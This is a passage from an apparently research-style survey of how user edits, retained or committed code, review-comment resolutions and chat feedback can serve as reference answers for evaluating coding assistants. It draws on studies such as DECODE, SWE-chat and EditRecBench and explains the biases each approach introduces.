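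This tolerance for noise is encouraging, but the simulated mistakes came from random variation in what the expert wrote. Real users may all overlook the same bug, and such shared errors don't average out.

### An edit as a choice

To decide how much an edit reveals, we also need to know what else the user could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, *C*. If each option is itself an output with value *r*, the probability that a person picks option *c* is

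P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β*r(c)*) / Σ exp(β*r(c′)*), summing over every option *c′* in *C*

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best option. The formula assumes that she makes worse mistakes less often, and that the evaluator knows which options she had.

The second assumption is harder to meet. Suppose β is 2 and the developer values the four lines at 1 and the seven lines at 2. She would value a single line that calls a well-tested function elsewhere in the project at 4. Given only the first two options, she picks the seven lines 88% of the time. If she also knew about the single line, she would pick the seven lines less than 2% of the time.

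She had never heard of the other function, so an evaluator who sees her keep the seven lines and assumes that she considered everything will wrongly conclude that she doesn't much like the single line. Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options implicit is risky because a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong conclusions about what people value. Using a snapshot as a reference is an extreme case, because it treats the code she kept as the best of everything she could have written. Treating the edit as a choice between the old version and the new one assumes much less about which options she considered.

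### Why an unedited output is weak evidence

The choice formula has no term for effort, but editing takes work. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, included effort in a model of people who push a robot arm to correct its path. Written for outputs instead of paths, their formula is

P(*ȳ* | *y*) ∝ exp(*r(ȳ)* − λ‖*ȳ* − *y*‖²)

People still favour results they value, but each result carries a penalty for effort that grows with the square of its distance from what they were given. The constant λ sets how heavily that effort counts. For code, some measure of editing work would have to replace physical distance.

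We can use this to work out how strongly "no edit" suggests that the user is satisfied. In this invented example, she either leaves the output alone or makes one particular edit, which would gain her 2 units of value if she is dissatisfied and nothing if she is satisfied. Before looking at the log, the evaluator considers satisfaction and dissatisfaction equally likely.

| Effort cost of the edit | Chance she leaves the output if satisfied | Chance she leaves it if dissatisfied | Chance she is satisfied, given no edit |
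|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Leaving an output unedited is fairly good evidence that the user was satisfied if editing takes no effort, but almost no evidence if editing takes a lot. High retention should therefore count for less when an output is long or hard to change.

Effort also affects the edits that people do make. Suppose a draft is at 0 on a scale of how thoroughly code is commented, and the developer wants 10. Let the value she loses be the square of the remaining distance, and let λ be 1. She then does best by stopping at 5, because further improvement would be worth less to her than the effort it takes. If the draft had been at 20, she would have stopped at 15. Her edits produce two different reference answers, each pulled towards the draft it came from, even though she wants exactly 10 both times. This pull is in addition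 to any influence the draft has on her taste, and only experiments that vary the draft can measure the total.

An edit can also include accidental changes. Losey and colleagues give the example of someone who pushes a robot's arm to bring a cup of coffee closer to the table and tilts the cup in the process. One of their methods estimates which single feature the person meant to change and learns only from that. A developer who retypes a line to restore a warning may also change a variable name she had no opinion about, and a snapshot records both changes in the same way.

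### Three ways to learn from the same edit

Researchers who train models on edits have had to choose among these assumptions. Gao and colleagues (2024) set up two tasks, writing emails and writing summaries, in which a simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of article. The assistant had to work out these preferences from the user's edits alone. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adapted these tasks to compare three ways of using an edit.

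| Reading of the edit | What the model learns to do | When this is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Write the edited version, by maximising the average of log π(*ȳ* \| *x*), where π is the probability that the model gives to an output | Users usually get to the best answer, or close to it, in one edit |
| Preference | Favour the edited version over the original | Edits go in the right direction, and the logs cover the kinds of output the new model might write |
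| Cost | Write outputs that need little editing | The amount of editing follows a simple pattern that a model can learn from the logs |

Using a snapshot as the reference requires the same assumption as the supervision reading, while retention scores correspond to the cost reading.

The theorems for supervision and preference rest on an assumption about how people edit. Let *q(ȳ | x, y)* be the probability that a user turns *y* into *ȳ*, and let π\* be the ideal model. Misra and colleagues assume that

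*q(ȳ | x, y)* / *q(y | x, ȳ)* = π\*(*ȳ* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

If the ideal model would write *ȳ* twice as often as *y*, users must turn *y* into *ȳ* twice as often as they do the reverse. This can easily fail when one edit takes less work than the other. For example, the ideal model might write a function with documentation twice as often as one without. Users who receive the version without documentation add it 5% of the time because writing it is tedious, while those who receive the documented version delete the documentation 10% of the time. The ratio of these rates should be 2 but is 0.5, and a model trained on these preferences would learn to leave documentation out.

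The second assumption is that a user has a chance of at least γ of reaching the best output from any draft. One round of editing then shrinks the distance between the outputs and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times what it was. If the distance starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it falls to 0.1 or less when γ is 0.8, but is only guaranteed to fall to 0.45 or less when γ is 0.1. A model trained to imitate the edits keeps the remaining distance, however many examples it is trained on. The bound for the preference reading doesn't include this remaining distance, but that reading needs more data when the logged outputs cover too little of what the new model might write. The bound for the cost reading doesn't depend on either assumption about users.

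In the experiments, "strong" simulated users fixed everything they disliked, while "weak" ones fixed a random part of it. Misra and colleagues trained on edits from one kind of user, then measured how much a strong user still had to change, relative to the length of the output. On summaries, supervision cut this from 0.95 to 0.54 when the training edits were complete, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 when they were partial, which fits the theory. The preference reading did better than supervision with partial edits, at 0.83, but with complete edits it did worse than no training, at 1.08. On emails, the preference reading beat supervision in both cases. Training on both readings together worked best on summaries, with 0.21 for complete edits and 0.36 for partial ones. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost reading because it was hard to implement.

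All three theorems define the ideal model by how little users edit its outputs, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If users leave poor outputs alone because fixing them is too much trouble, a model that writes such outputs counts as close to ideal. The theorems can show how to reduce editing, but they assume that less editing means a more satisfied user.

### When behaviour doesn't reveal what people value

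Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that people who build algorithms often make this kind of leap. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, and the data contain only behaviour. Their example is a pantry that restocks itself with whatever its owner eats. When he finishes every bag of crisps, it orders larger ones, although he had been buying small bags to stop himself from overeating. More data would improve its predictions of what he eats without revealing that he wants to eat less.

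A model of social media in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, makes the problem exact. A user scrolls through a series of items, each worth *v̄* to her on average, and gives up *W* per item by not doing something else. After each item she still wants more with probability *q*, and once she doesn't, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability *p* of tempting her to continue regardless. As long as the visit is worth making, its expected value and length are

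- value: (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- length: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The formulas assume that items are independent and equally good on average, and that the user knows roughly what a visit will be worth to her. With *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, she sees five items and gains 5 units of value. If the platform makes its content more interesting and *q* rises to 8/9, she sees nine items and gains 9 units. If the platform instead makes its content more tempting and *p* rises to 0.8, she also sees nine items but gains only 1 unit. Both changes lengthen the session equally, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it has helped her.

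Programmers who accept an edit usually aren't fighting temptation, so this mechanism probably matters less for code. But effort, unnoticed bugs and ignorance of better options can have the same effect. Programmers may keep more of the code because it got better or because it became too long to check.

Behaviour is still useful despite this problem, and Kleinberg et al. argue that even a partial solution can be valuable. For example, people tend to click search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Once researchers had measured this habit, search engines could allow for it without understanding everything about their users. Another approach is to compare quick reactions with more deliberate ones, since a large difference suggests that the quick ones may be misleading. A platform can also survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to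 their satisfaction, and apply the result to everyone else.

An evaluator of coding assistants could ask some developers who left an output unedited whether they were happy with it. Their answers would help fill in the table above with real numbers for different lengths and types of code, but only if other users resemble the sample. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour also reduces the bias but does not remove it, because even a careful user may not know about a better option.

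Edits can be informative even when no single final version is a good reference. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), nine programmers corrected AI-written solutions to a few small tasks, with unit tests to check their work. The researchers recorded what share of the programmers changed each piece of code. In a study with 30 programmers, participants finished faster when the tool highlighted the pieces most likely to need editing. Highlighting the pieces the model had given the lowest probability didn't help. The method needs several people to edit the same output, which is rare in ordinary use.

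### How wrong references distort a comparison

If some references remain wrong, their effect on a model's score is easy to calculate. Let *v* be the share of references that are valid, meaning that they really would have satisfied the user. If a model matches valid references at rate *a* and invalid ones at rate *b*, then

score = *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*

For illustration, take *v* = 0.22, the share of half-hour snapshots that the Google researchers kept after reading them (107 of 496).

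| | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.276 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.210 |
| Model B, if its outputs shaped the references | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.288 |

In the first two rows the ranking is right, but a difference of 30 percentage points has shrunk to less than 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 660 requests per model, compared with about 30 if every reference were valid. A large log can supply that many.

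It can't solve the problem in the third row, where B matches more of the invalid references than A does because of settling or anchoring. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to put B ahead, although B gives users what they want much less often. With these rates, A is ahead only if more than 25% of the references are valid.

An evaluator who knows *v* and *b* can solve the equation for *a*, but when most references are invalid, a small error in *b* causes a large error in *a*. If she assumes *b* is 0.1 for Model B when it is really 0.2, she will estimate B's true rate as 0.95 instead of 0.6. Checking the references by hand is slower but safer. If that raised *v* to 0.9, Model A would score 0.82 and Model B 0.56, even if B kept its advantage on the remaining invalid references.

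## What logs show about later edits to AI-written code

Usage logs record when developers stop editing a model's code, what they change and how much they keep, but not what they wanted. These records help test whether a snapshot of the code is likely to contain the finished task and no unrelated work.

### Following a completion through later versions

The most detailed record of such edits is DECODE, a dataset that Liang and colleagues built from snapshots taken by an editor extension. It contains 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit, from 1,141 developers. The pairs form 5,831 trajectories, each following one accepted completion (code that a model inserted at the cursor) through its later versions.

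The hard part is finding the completion again in a file that keeps changing around it. Liang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They looked for later copies of the file by comparing its opening lines with those of the developer's other saved files.
2. They compared each copy with the previous one, using a standard program that lists changed lines, and mapped the changes back to the completion. This reduced 6.5 million lines of code to about 772,000.
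3. They kept a later version only if its CodeBERTScore against the completion was at least 0.68. This score uses a language model to measure how similar two pieces of code are. They also kept versions with a score of 0, which meant that the developer had removed the completion entirely.

In early tests, about 68% of the versions passed the threshold. Some of the others were probably unrelated code that the first two steps had matched by mistake, but code also gets a low score when a developer completely rewrites a completion. The number of trajectories hardly changed, so the threshold mostly shortened them. The last version in DECODE is therefore the last one that still resembled the model's output, and the developer's final code may have been very different. The threshold also keeps light edits and complete removals but drops heavy rewrites, which makes developers look more inclined to either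 keep a completion nearly intact or remove it entirely.

To check the tracing, researchers hand-marked the edits between the first and last versions in 125 trajectories, deliberately including difficult cases such as long trajectories. The automatic method found 94.7% of the edits, and its extracts overlapped with the hand-marked ones by 88.1%. That is accurate enough to study when and where people edit, but it doesn't show whether an edit was related to the original task. In 5,134 of the trajectories, the model had continued the developer's code without a written request, so there was no request to compare the edits with.

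### When people stop editing, and what they change

Half of the trajectories last longer than 49.7 minutes, so a snapshot at 30 minutes, as in the Google study, would miss the last recorded version in more than half of them. But most of the editing happens much earlier, and it drops steeply about 15 minutes after the developer accepts the completion. The longest trajectory runs for 283.5 days, and the developer was almost certainly working on something else by then.

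An LLM judge labelled 56% of the edited versions as changes to what the code does, 14% as quality improvements such as fixed syntax or new comments, 10% as customisation such as renaming a variable, and 9% as removals. On average, removals came first, followed by quality improvements, customisation and changes to what the code does. Liang and colleagues infer that developers first decide whether to keep the code, then fix its errors, adapt it to their needs and finally extend or alter its functionality.

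If they are right, early snapshots contain mostly repairs and later ones contain more new work. However, the largest category mixes repairs with new work. In the "simplify this" example, restoring the warning and adding an option for inactive customers both change what the function does, but only the first relates to the request. The 56% may also be too high, because the judge's instructions gave functionality priority when a line was ambiguous. The judge agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs.

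Developers abandoned 31% of completions within the first 15 minutes. Their first edit was to remove the code in 21% of cases, and removal came straight after 23% of attempts to customise it. An abandoned completion suggests that the output was wrong or that the developer no longer needed it. Either way, an evaluator has no corrected version to use as a reference.

Liang and colleagues conclude that developers put little effort into editing AI-written code, citing evidence that most completions end up either largely intact or gone, and that in 36% of cases developers had written less than 5% of the final code. But in the median trajectory, the final code differs from the original completion by 329 single-character changes, and the median completion was only 97 characters long. Many developers must have written much more code in the same place, and the log doesn't show whether it belonged to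 the original task.

The completions came from 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models make fewer mistakes, and developers now give them much larger tasks, so the 31% is best treated as a historical figure. The mix of edit types may change less over time, since it varied very little among the 20 models.

### Predicting the final version from the first edit

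If edits reveal what a developer wants, a capable model should be able to predict the later ones from the first. Liang and colleagues gave models a completion and the developer's first edit, and asked them to predict the final version. They cut each trajectory off after 10 minutes, a third of the wait in the Google study, so that it would cover a single task. They also left out trajectories that ended in deletion, about a fifth of the total.

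The real files had no tests, so the researchers measured correctness on 15 small Python problems they wrote, in which the intended edit was clear. A judge graded each prediction from 0, for undoing the developer's edit, to 3, for a fully correct result. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.71 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.69. The best small model the researchers had trained on DECODE scored 0.53.

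In 71% of their errors, the large models undid the developer's edit and went back to the original completion. In one problem, the developer had begun to add a comment inside a nested loop, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the loop instead of completing the comment.

After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced text closer to the expected answers than Qwen3-8B did (0.77 against 0.72), but Qwen3-8B had the better correctness score. With only 15 problems, the difference could be chance, but it illustrates why the researchers do not treat similarity as proof of understanding.

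### How much agent-written code reaches a commit

Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps, and they often revise their own work. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records what an agent does and links it to the resulting commit. They replay every change the agent made to a file, tagging each line as either the agent's or already there, and check which of the agent's lines appear in the commit. This gives two measures of retention:

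- coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all the lines the agent wrote
- survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines present when it finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and, after a complaint, replaces 20 of them. The developer then commits 72 of the final 100. Efficiency is 60%, because the agent wrote 120 lines in total, while the survival rate is 72%, because it counts only the 100 lines that remained after the rewrite. In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically rewrite their own lines because a user objected. The survival rate leaves out those earlier failures, as a snapshot of the code at the commit would.

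Users deleted 29.8% of everything the agents wrote before committing, which was the largest loss. They rewrote a much smaller share by hand. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form, so most were rejections rather than code that had been moved or reworded. As in DECODE, people often discarded code without leaving a repaired version.

The true retention rates are probably lower, because the data do not include sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's output. If those sessions contained a tenth of all agent-written code, efficiency would be about 53% instead of 59.4%. Baumann and colleagues could clearly match code to a commit in only 47.7% of sessions, and about 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own project.

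In the April 2026 version of the dataset, efficiency was only 44.3%. Since then, the number of sessions has more than tripled, and the share from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has fallen from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved, but the sample changed too much to attribute the whole increase in efficiency to better agents.

Users often objected to an agent's work before committing it. In Claude Code sessions, about 46% of prompts pushed back on what the agent had done, and interruptions bring the total to 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The researchers also count changes of plan, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as pushback, though these may have nothing to do with the quality of the output.

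An LLM judge counted the pushback. When it only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback, it matched the human label on 79 of 100 prompts. If all its errors ran in the same direction, the true rate could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower. Even the lowest rate in that range would be a problem for anyone using the commit as a reference answer, because the committed code often responds to several later messages as well as the first request. A new model given only the first request would have to guess what the later messages added.

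### More code kept, more security flaws

Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, as it did in 41.1% of sessions. Another 33.9% were collaborative, with code from both the user and the agent. In the rest, the user wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining or debugging.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
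|---|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Survival rate | – | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| New security flaws per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, but the code they committed introduced security flaws at almost four times the rate of code written only by humans. The researchers counted flaws with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, and excluded any that were there before the commit.

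They offer two explanations for the higher retention: the agent's output may have suited the request better, or users may have examined it less closely. We would expect extra flaws if users looked less closely, but a security flaw is also easy to miss in code that otherwise does exactly what the user wanted, so both explanations could be true. Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding as in the other modes, which suggests they at least paid attention to problems they could see.

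The flaw counts also have limits. Vibe coding may be more common in projects where such flaws are likely anyway. A single Semgrep rule flagged a third of the new flaws across all sessions. It checks how projects refer to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds and tests.

The definition of vibe coding could also raise its retention figure. If a user rewrites enough of the agent's lines, the agent's share of the commit falls below 99% and the session counts as collaborative. This probably explains little of the gap, because more than half of it comes from deletions, which don't add any human code. Deletions accounted for 26.7% of the agent's lines in vibe coding and 31.7% in collaborative sessions. Reviewers could better separate the two explanations by grading code from both kinds of session without knowing which was which. Until then, higher retention is weak evidence that an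 assistant is better.

### Choosing when to take the snapshot

Evaluators have checked the later code at very different times. Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, waited 30 seconds before checking the code. Their extension, Code4Me, offered completions from three early language models to about 1,200 users in 2022 and 2023. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's Keep Rate, the share of an agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals, but don't specify the intervals. TensorZero's *Automatically Evaluating AI Coding Assistants with Each Git Commit* uses the developer's next commit. At Google, Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, used the edit a programmer had made to resolve a colleague's comment.

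| Later code | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|
| The line after 30 seconds (Izadi and colleagues) | Unrelated work | Unfinished work, and mistakes that the developer hasn't noticed yet |
| Changes that remain after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz) | Unfinished work, if the interval is long | Unrelated work, if the interval is long |
| The next commit (TensorZero) | Unfinished work, because the developer has decided to save the result | Unrelated work that went into the same commit |
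| The edit that resolves a review comment (Frömmgen and colleagues) | Unrelated work, because the comment describes the task | Selection, because only code that drew a comment enters the data |

Izadi and colleagues waited 30 seconds to give developers time to correct mistakes in the suggestion, which is reasonable for a single line. Even completions that users had accepted mostly scored between 50 and 80 out of 100 on a measure of how many words and symbols they shared, in the same order, with the later line. Users were evidently changing them within half a minute. The researchers dropped about 31% of nearly 2 million completions because either the user wrote nothing afterward or the models produced nothing.

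The researchers also read 1,690 requests by hand, each with predictions from all three models. They found 605 predictions that users had not accepted but that exactly matched the later line. These would be failures if scored by acceptance, but they are correct when scored against the snapshot. Another 112 predictions were valid alternatives that are wrong when scored against the snapshot. Some users may also have taken their line from a competing assistant, which would make the reference another model's output.

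Keep Rate falls when users change the agent's code by hand and when they ask the agent to fix it. Heule and Katz interpret both as signs that the first response was poor, although a later feature can also replace good code. Cursor compares the rate between versions of its agent that run side by side on real requests. Such unrelated changes should lower both versions' rates by about the same amount, so they distort the comparison less than the rate itself.

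TensorZero's method matches each model output to part of a commit. After each commit, a program collects the model's outputs since the previous commit and converts the code into syntax trees, which represent its structure. For each snippet in an output, the program finds the part of the commit whose tree can be reached from the snippet's tree with the fewest changes. It divides the number of changes by the size of the snippet's tree, averages the results across the output's snippets and subtracts the average from 1. An output with one 40-node snippet whose closest match is 6 changes away scores 1 − 6/40 = 0.85.

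The program also stores the matching part of the commit as a demonstration of what the model should have written. It chooses these proxy references automatically by their resemblance to the output, so if a developer throws a snippet away and writes something else, the program still saves the nearest piece of committed code as the right answer. TensorZero describes coding data as noisy and recommends assigning models to requests at random before drawing conclusions about which model is better.

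Searching for the closest match excludes some of the unrelated code that is common in commits. In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) wanted commits in which each edit followed logically from the previous ones. They first selected small commits, with edits of no more than five lines each, all within a stretch of 80 lines. A language model still classified only 3,211 of the 3,955 (81%) as coherent. In one example of an incoherent commit, the developer updated a version number and changed the author's email address. Large commits probably mix unrelated edits more often.

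### Edits that answer a review comment

Code review solves part of this problem because it ties an edit to a written request. A colleague comments on a particular line, and the code's author changes it. Frömmgen and colleagues trained a model to suggest these changes and scored its suggestions by whether they exactly matched the author's edits. Their test edits came from reviews without AI help, so the tool's suggestions could not have influenced the reference answers. The other three methods lack this protection against anchoring.

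Exact matching counts an equally good alternative as wrong. Frömmgen and colleagues point out that a test with live users can count it as right, because a code author can accept an edit she would not have written herself. After deployment, code authors used the tool's suggestions to address 7.5% of all reviewers' comments.

*Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023), an earlier account of the project, allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of test. The team set the model's confidence threshold so that half of its suggestions would be correct on past reviews. In live use, code authors applied 40% to 50% of the suggestions they previewed. The figures are close, but code authors previewed only about 40% of the suggestions and may have chosen the more promising ones.

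Later changes give evidence about many more cases than ratings do. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) evaluates AutoCommenter, a Google tool that automatically comments on code. Developers gave explicit feedback on about 10% of its comments in code review, while later changes to the code appeared to resolve about 40%.

A later edit to a line doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The first revision only reformats the line. The second rejects −3 but still accepts zero. The third rejects both, and the fourth accepts zero again. An evaluator who uses either the first revision or the latest one as the correct answer will be wrong.

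Alenezi measured how often this kind of mistake occurred in artificial revision histories with 441 such problems. Treating a problem as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Running small tests based on the reviewer's comment, and repeating them whenever relevant code changed, reduced this error rate to 13%. The rates in real projects may be very different, but the four revisions illustrate why waiting longer does not guarantee a better reference.

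### Telling human edits from agent edits

Later code is most informative when we know who changed it. Ordinary telemetry, the automatic record of activity in an editor, often doesn't show this because it records text appearing or disappearing but has no access to the coding assistant. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem et al., 2026) describes an existing tool that has to infer which edits came from an AI, using clues such as the size of the insertion. The tool may therefore mistake an agent's one-character correction for a person's typing, or 20 lines that a developer pasted from another file for an agent's work.

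Who made a later edit, and why, affects what an evaluator can infer from it. If the developer in the "simplify this" example restores the warning herself, the line is direct evidence of what she wanted. If she asks the agent to restore it, the line is the agent's interpretation of a second request. If the agent changes the line while working on something else, the edit may not reflect her wishes at all.

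FlightRecorder, an extension that Dick and colleagues built, reads GitHub Copilot's log. Whenever it detects an accepted completion or an edit by Copilot's agent, it saves a copy of the files with the time and type of the event. This is a much more reliable way to identify the AI's edits than going by their size. But the extension saves an agent's edit before the developer can review it, so researchers have to infer from later copies whether the developer rejected it. It also doesn't yet save human edits separately, but Dick and colleagues plan to add this.

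They tried the extension with 18 computer science students, who worked on a small project for an hour, and obtained valid data from 16. Some students worked alone with Copilot and others in pairs. The pairs wrote almost no code by hand and instead gave the agent instructions. The sample included only five pairs, but if ordinary work followed the same pattern, there would be few human edits to study, and evaluators would have to rely mainly on what developers told the agent.

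## Ratings and replies as evidence of what the user wanted

If the developer who asked for "simplify this" and lost her warning gave the output a thumbs-down, an evaluator would learn that something displeased her. A rating of two stars out of five would also show how displeased she was, although another user might give the same output three. The reply "that's wrong" would add nothing to a thumbs-down, but "the logging is wrong" would identify where the problem is. "Put the warning back for customers without an address" would specify what the output should have contained.

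A user's reply can serve as a reference answer only if it states what the output was missing, because an evaluator can then check any new output for that content. Such a reply still covers only one requirement. A model could keep the warning, return a function more tangled than the user's original fifteen lines, and still pass.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much each kind of reply helps a model repair an answer. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic. Another model inserted an error into each answer, such as a reversed condition, and wrote the replies a user might send. An LLM judge with access to the right fix then assessed whether a second attempt had repaired the error.

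| Reply | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Names the problem | 93% | 66% |
| States the fix | 96% | 81% |

Gemini gains little because it finds most of the errors unaided, but these were plain mistakes that a capable reader could spot. It is harder to tell from the code whether a developer cares about a warning, so stating the fix probably matters more for requests like hers.

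### How often replies contain a correction

In an earlier study of real conversations, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations between people and chatbots, each with at least two requests. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them:

- 37 repeated or rephrased the request
- 24 asked for clarification
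- 18 pointed out an error and said how to fix it
- 13 only said that the answer was wrong
- 9 were praise

At most 18 of the 223 conversations (8%) contained an explicit correction. Some rephrased requests also add content, but an evaluator has to compare the two versions to find it. Praise was the rarest kind of feedback, which makes sense because, unlike a correction, it doesn't help the user get an answer.

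Heule and Katz describe how Cursor uses a language model to assess whether a user was satisfied, based on her response to the agent's first output. They treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and pasting a stack trace (the error report that a crashing program prints) as a reliable sign that it didn't.

A developer who replies with a stack trace gives safer evidence than one who moves on, because something has definitely failed, though the fault may lie elsewhere in her project. A developer who moves on may not have noticed that her warning is gone. People also let errors pass. In 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Developers probably object more often, because they have more at stake than people chatting with a bot.

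As with Keep Rate, misread replies matter less when Cursor compares two versions of its agent, unless one version's bugs take longer to surface. Users of that version will move on before they notice the bugs, and so will appear satisfied.

Language models can also make mistakes when they identify feedback in users' replies. In the 2024 study, a model found 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback but also flagged 76 passages that the researchers had not counted. Current models should do better, but some replies are ambiguous even to people. One user who had asked a chatbot how it worked followed up with "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for missing information, while the researchers considered it a new question.

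### Why feedback is hard to learn from

The 2024 study then trained three models on answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals were base models, not yet trained to hold a conversation, so some of the gain may have come simply from training on good chats.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found more mixed results across two collections of conversations. People in LMSYS had mostly come to compare chatbots, while those in WildChat had received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. The requests that led to praise were better written than average in WildChat but worse than average in LMSYS, where many came from users who were encouraging a model to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward the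 answers to those requests.

Liu and colleagues then took the requests that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the complaint included. They compared the two answers on LMSYS using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The answer written with the complaint scored higher in 48% of pairs when the reward model was also given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't.

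Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on each kind of answer. With data from WildChat, training on answers that took account of users' complaints raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10. It lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. A complaint often contains something that wasn't in the original request, so this training rewards the model for adding details the user hasn't yet asked for.

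Some of those details would be wrong for the next user. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model put only 48% of it in that category. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Her correction is a good reference for what she wanted, but a new model that sees only her first message has no reason to make the recipe vegan.

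The same study also gives reason to doubt how Liu and colleagues measured improvement. Gemini 3 Flash fixed more of the inserted errors when it received a reply stating the fix, but a judge comparing its two attempts preferred the one written without the reply in 38% of cases and the one written with it in 27%, with the rest tied. In the 205 cases where only the attempt with the reply fixed the error, the judge chose that attempt just 55% of the time. The equivalent figure for Qwen3-8B was 81%, probably because the errors that the smaller model failed to fix were easier for the judge to see.

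The judge seemed to do even worse in real conversations, choosing the corrected answer from Gemini in 34% of such cases. That figure is doubtful because the automatic check of whether an answer had been corrected agreed poorly with human labels in real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors).

A reward model that isn't given the complaint may therefore have missed real improvements in Liu and colleagues' first test. Whether this explains Mistral-7B's large drop on WildBench is less clear, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers and did not train any models on them. Their results do suggest that a better way to use a correction is to give it to the judge and ask whether the new output satisfies it, which is easier than deciding which of two long answers is better.

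### The next request as a reference

*Edit Recommendation* turns this kind of check into an exact rule. Its benchmark, EditRecBench, was released in November 2026 and tests how well models predict 1,136 real WildChat requests, each from a different user who wanted to change code or text that an assistant had just written.

A language model first breaks the real request into atomic requirements, each consisting of a target and a change. If the developer wrote "put the warning back and return each address only once", there would be two:

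- target: customers without an address; change: log a warning
- target: the returned list; change: remove duplicates

A judge then labels each requirement as satisfied, contradicted or absent in the prediction. Let *R(e)* be the set of requirements in the real request *e*. The prediction *e′* counts as a match only if it satisfies all of them:

match(*e′*, *e*) = 1 if *e′* satisfies every requirement in *R(e)*, and 0 otherwise

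"Restore the warning" would fail because it leaves out the duplicates. A prediction may contain extra details as long as they don't conflict with the request. Each model makes five predictions per case, and its score, pass@5, is the share of cases in which at least one matches.

| Predictor | All requests | Requests with no new information | Requests with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47% | 57% | 18% |
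| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| Five popular requests, the same every time | 17% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 13% | 1% |

A request has new information if it includes something nobody could infer from the conversation so far. In one case, after the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, the user asked to add that the session could be held during the team's Monday meeting. Judging by the scores, about a quarter of the requests were like this.

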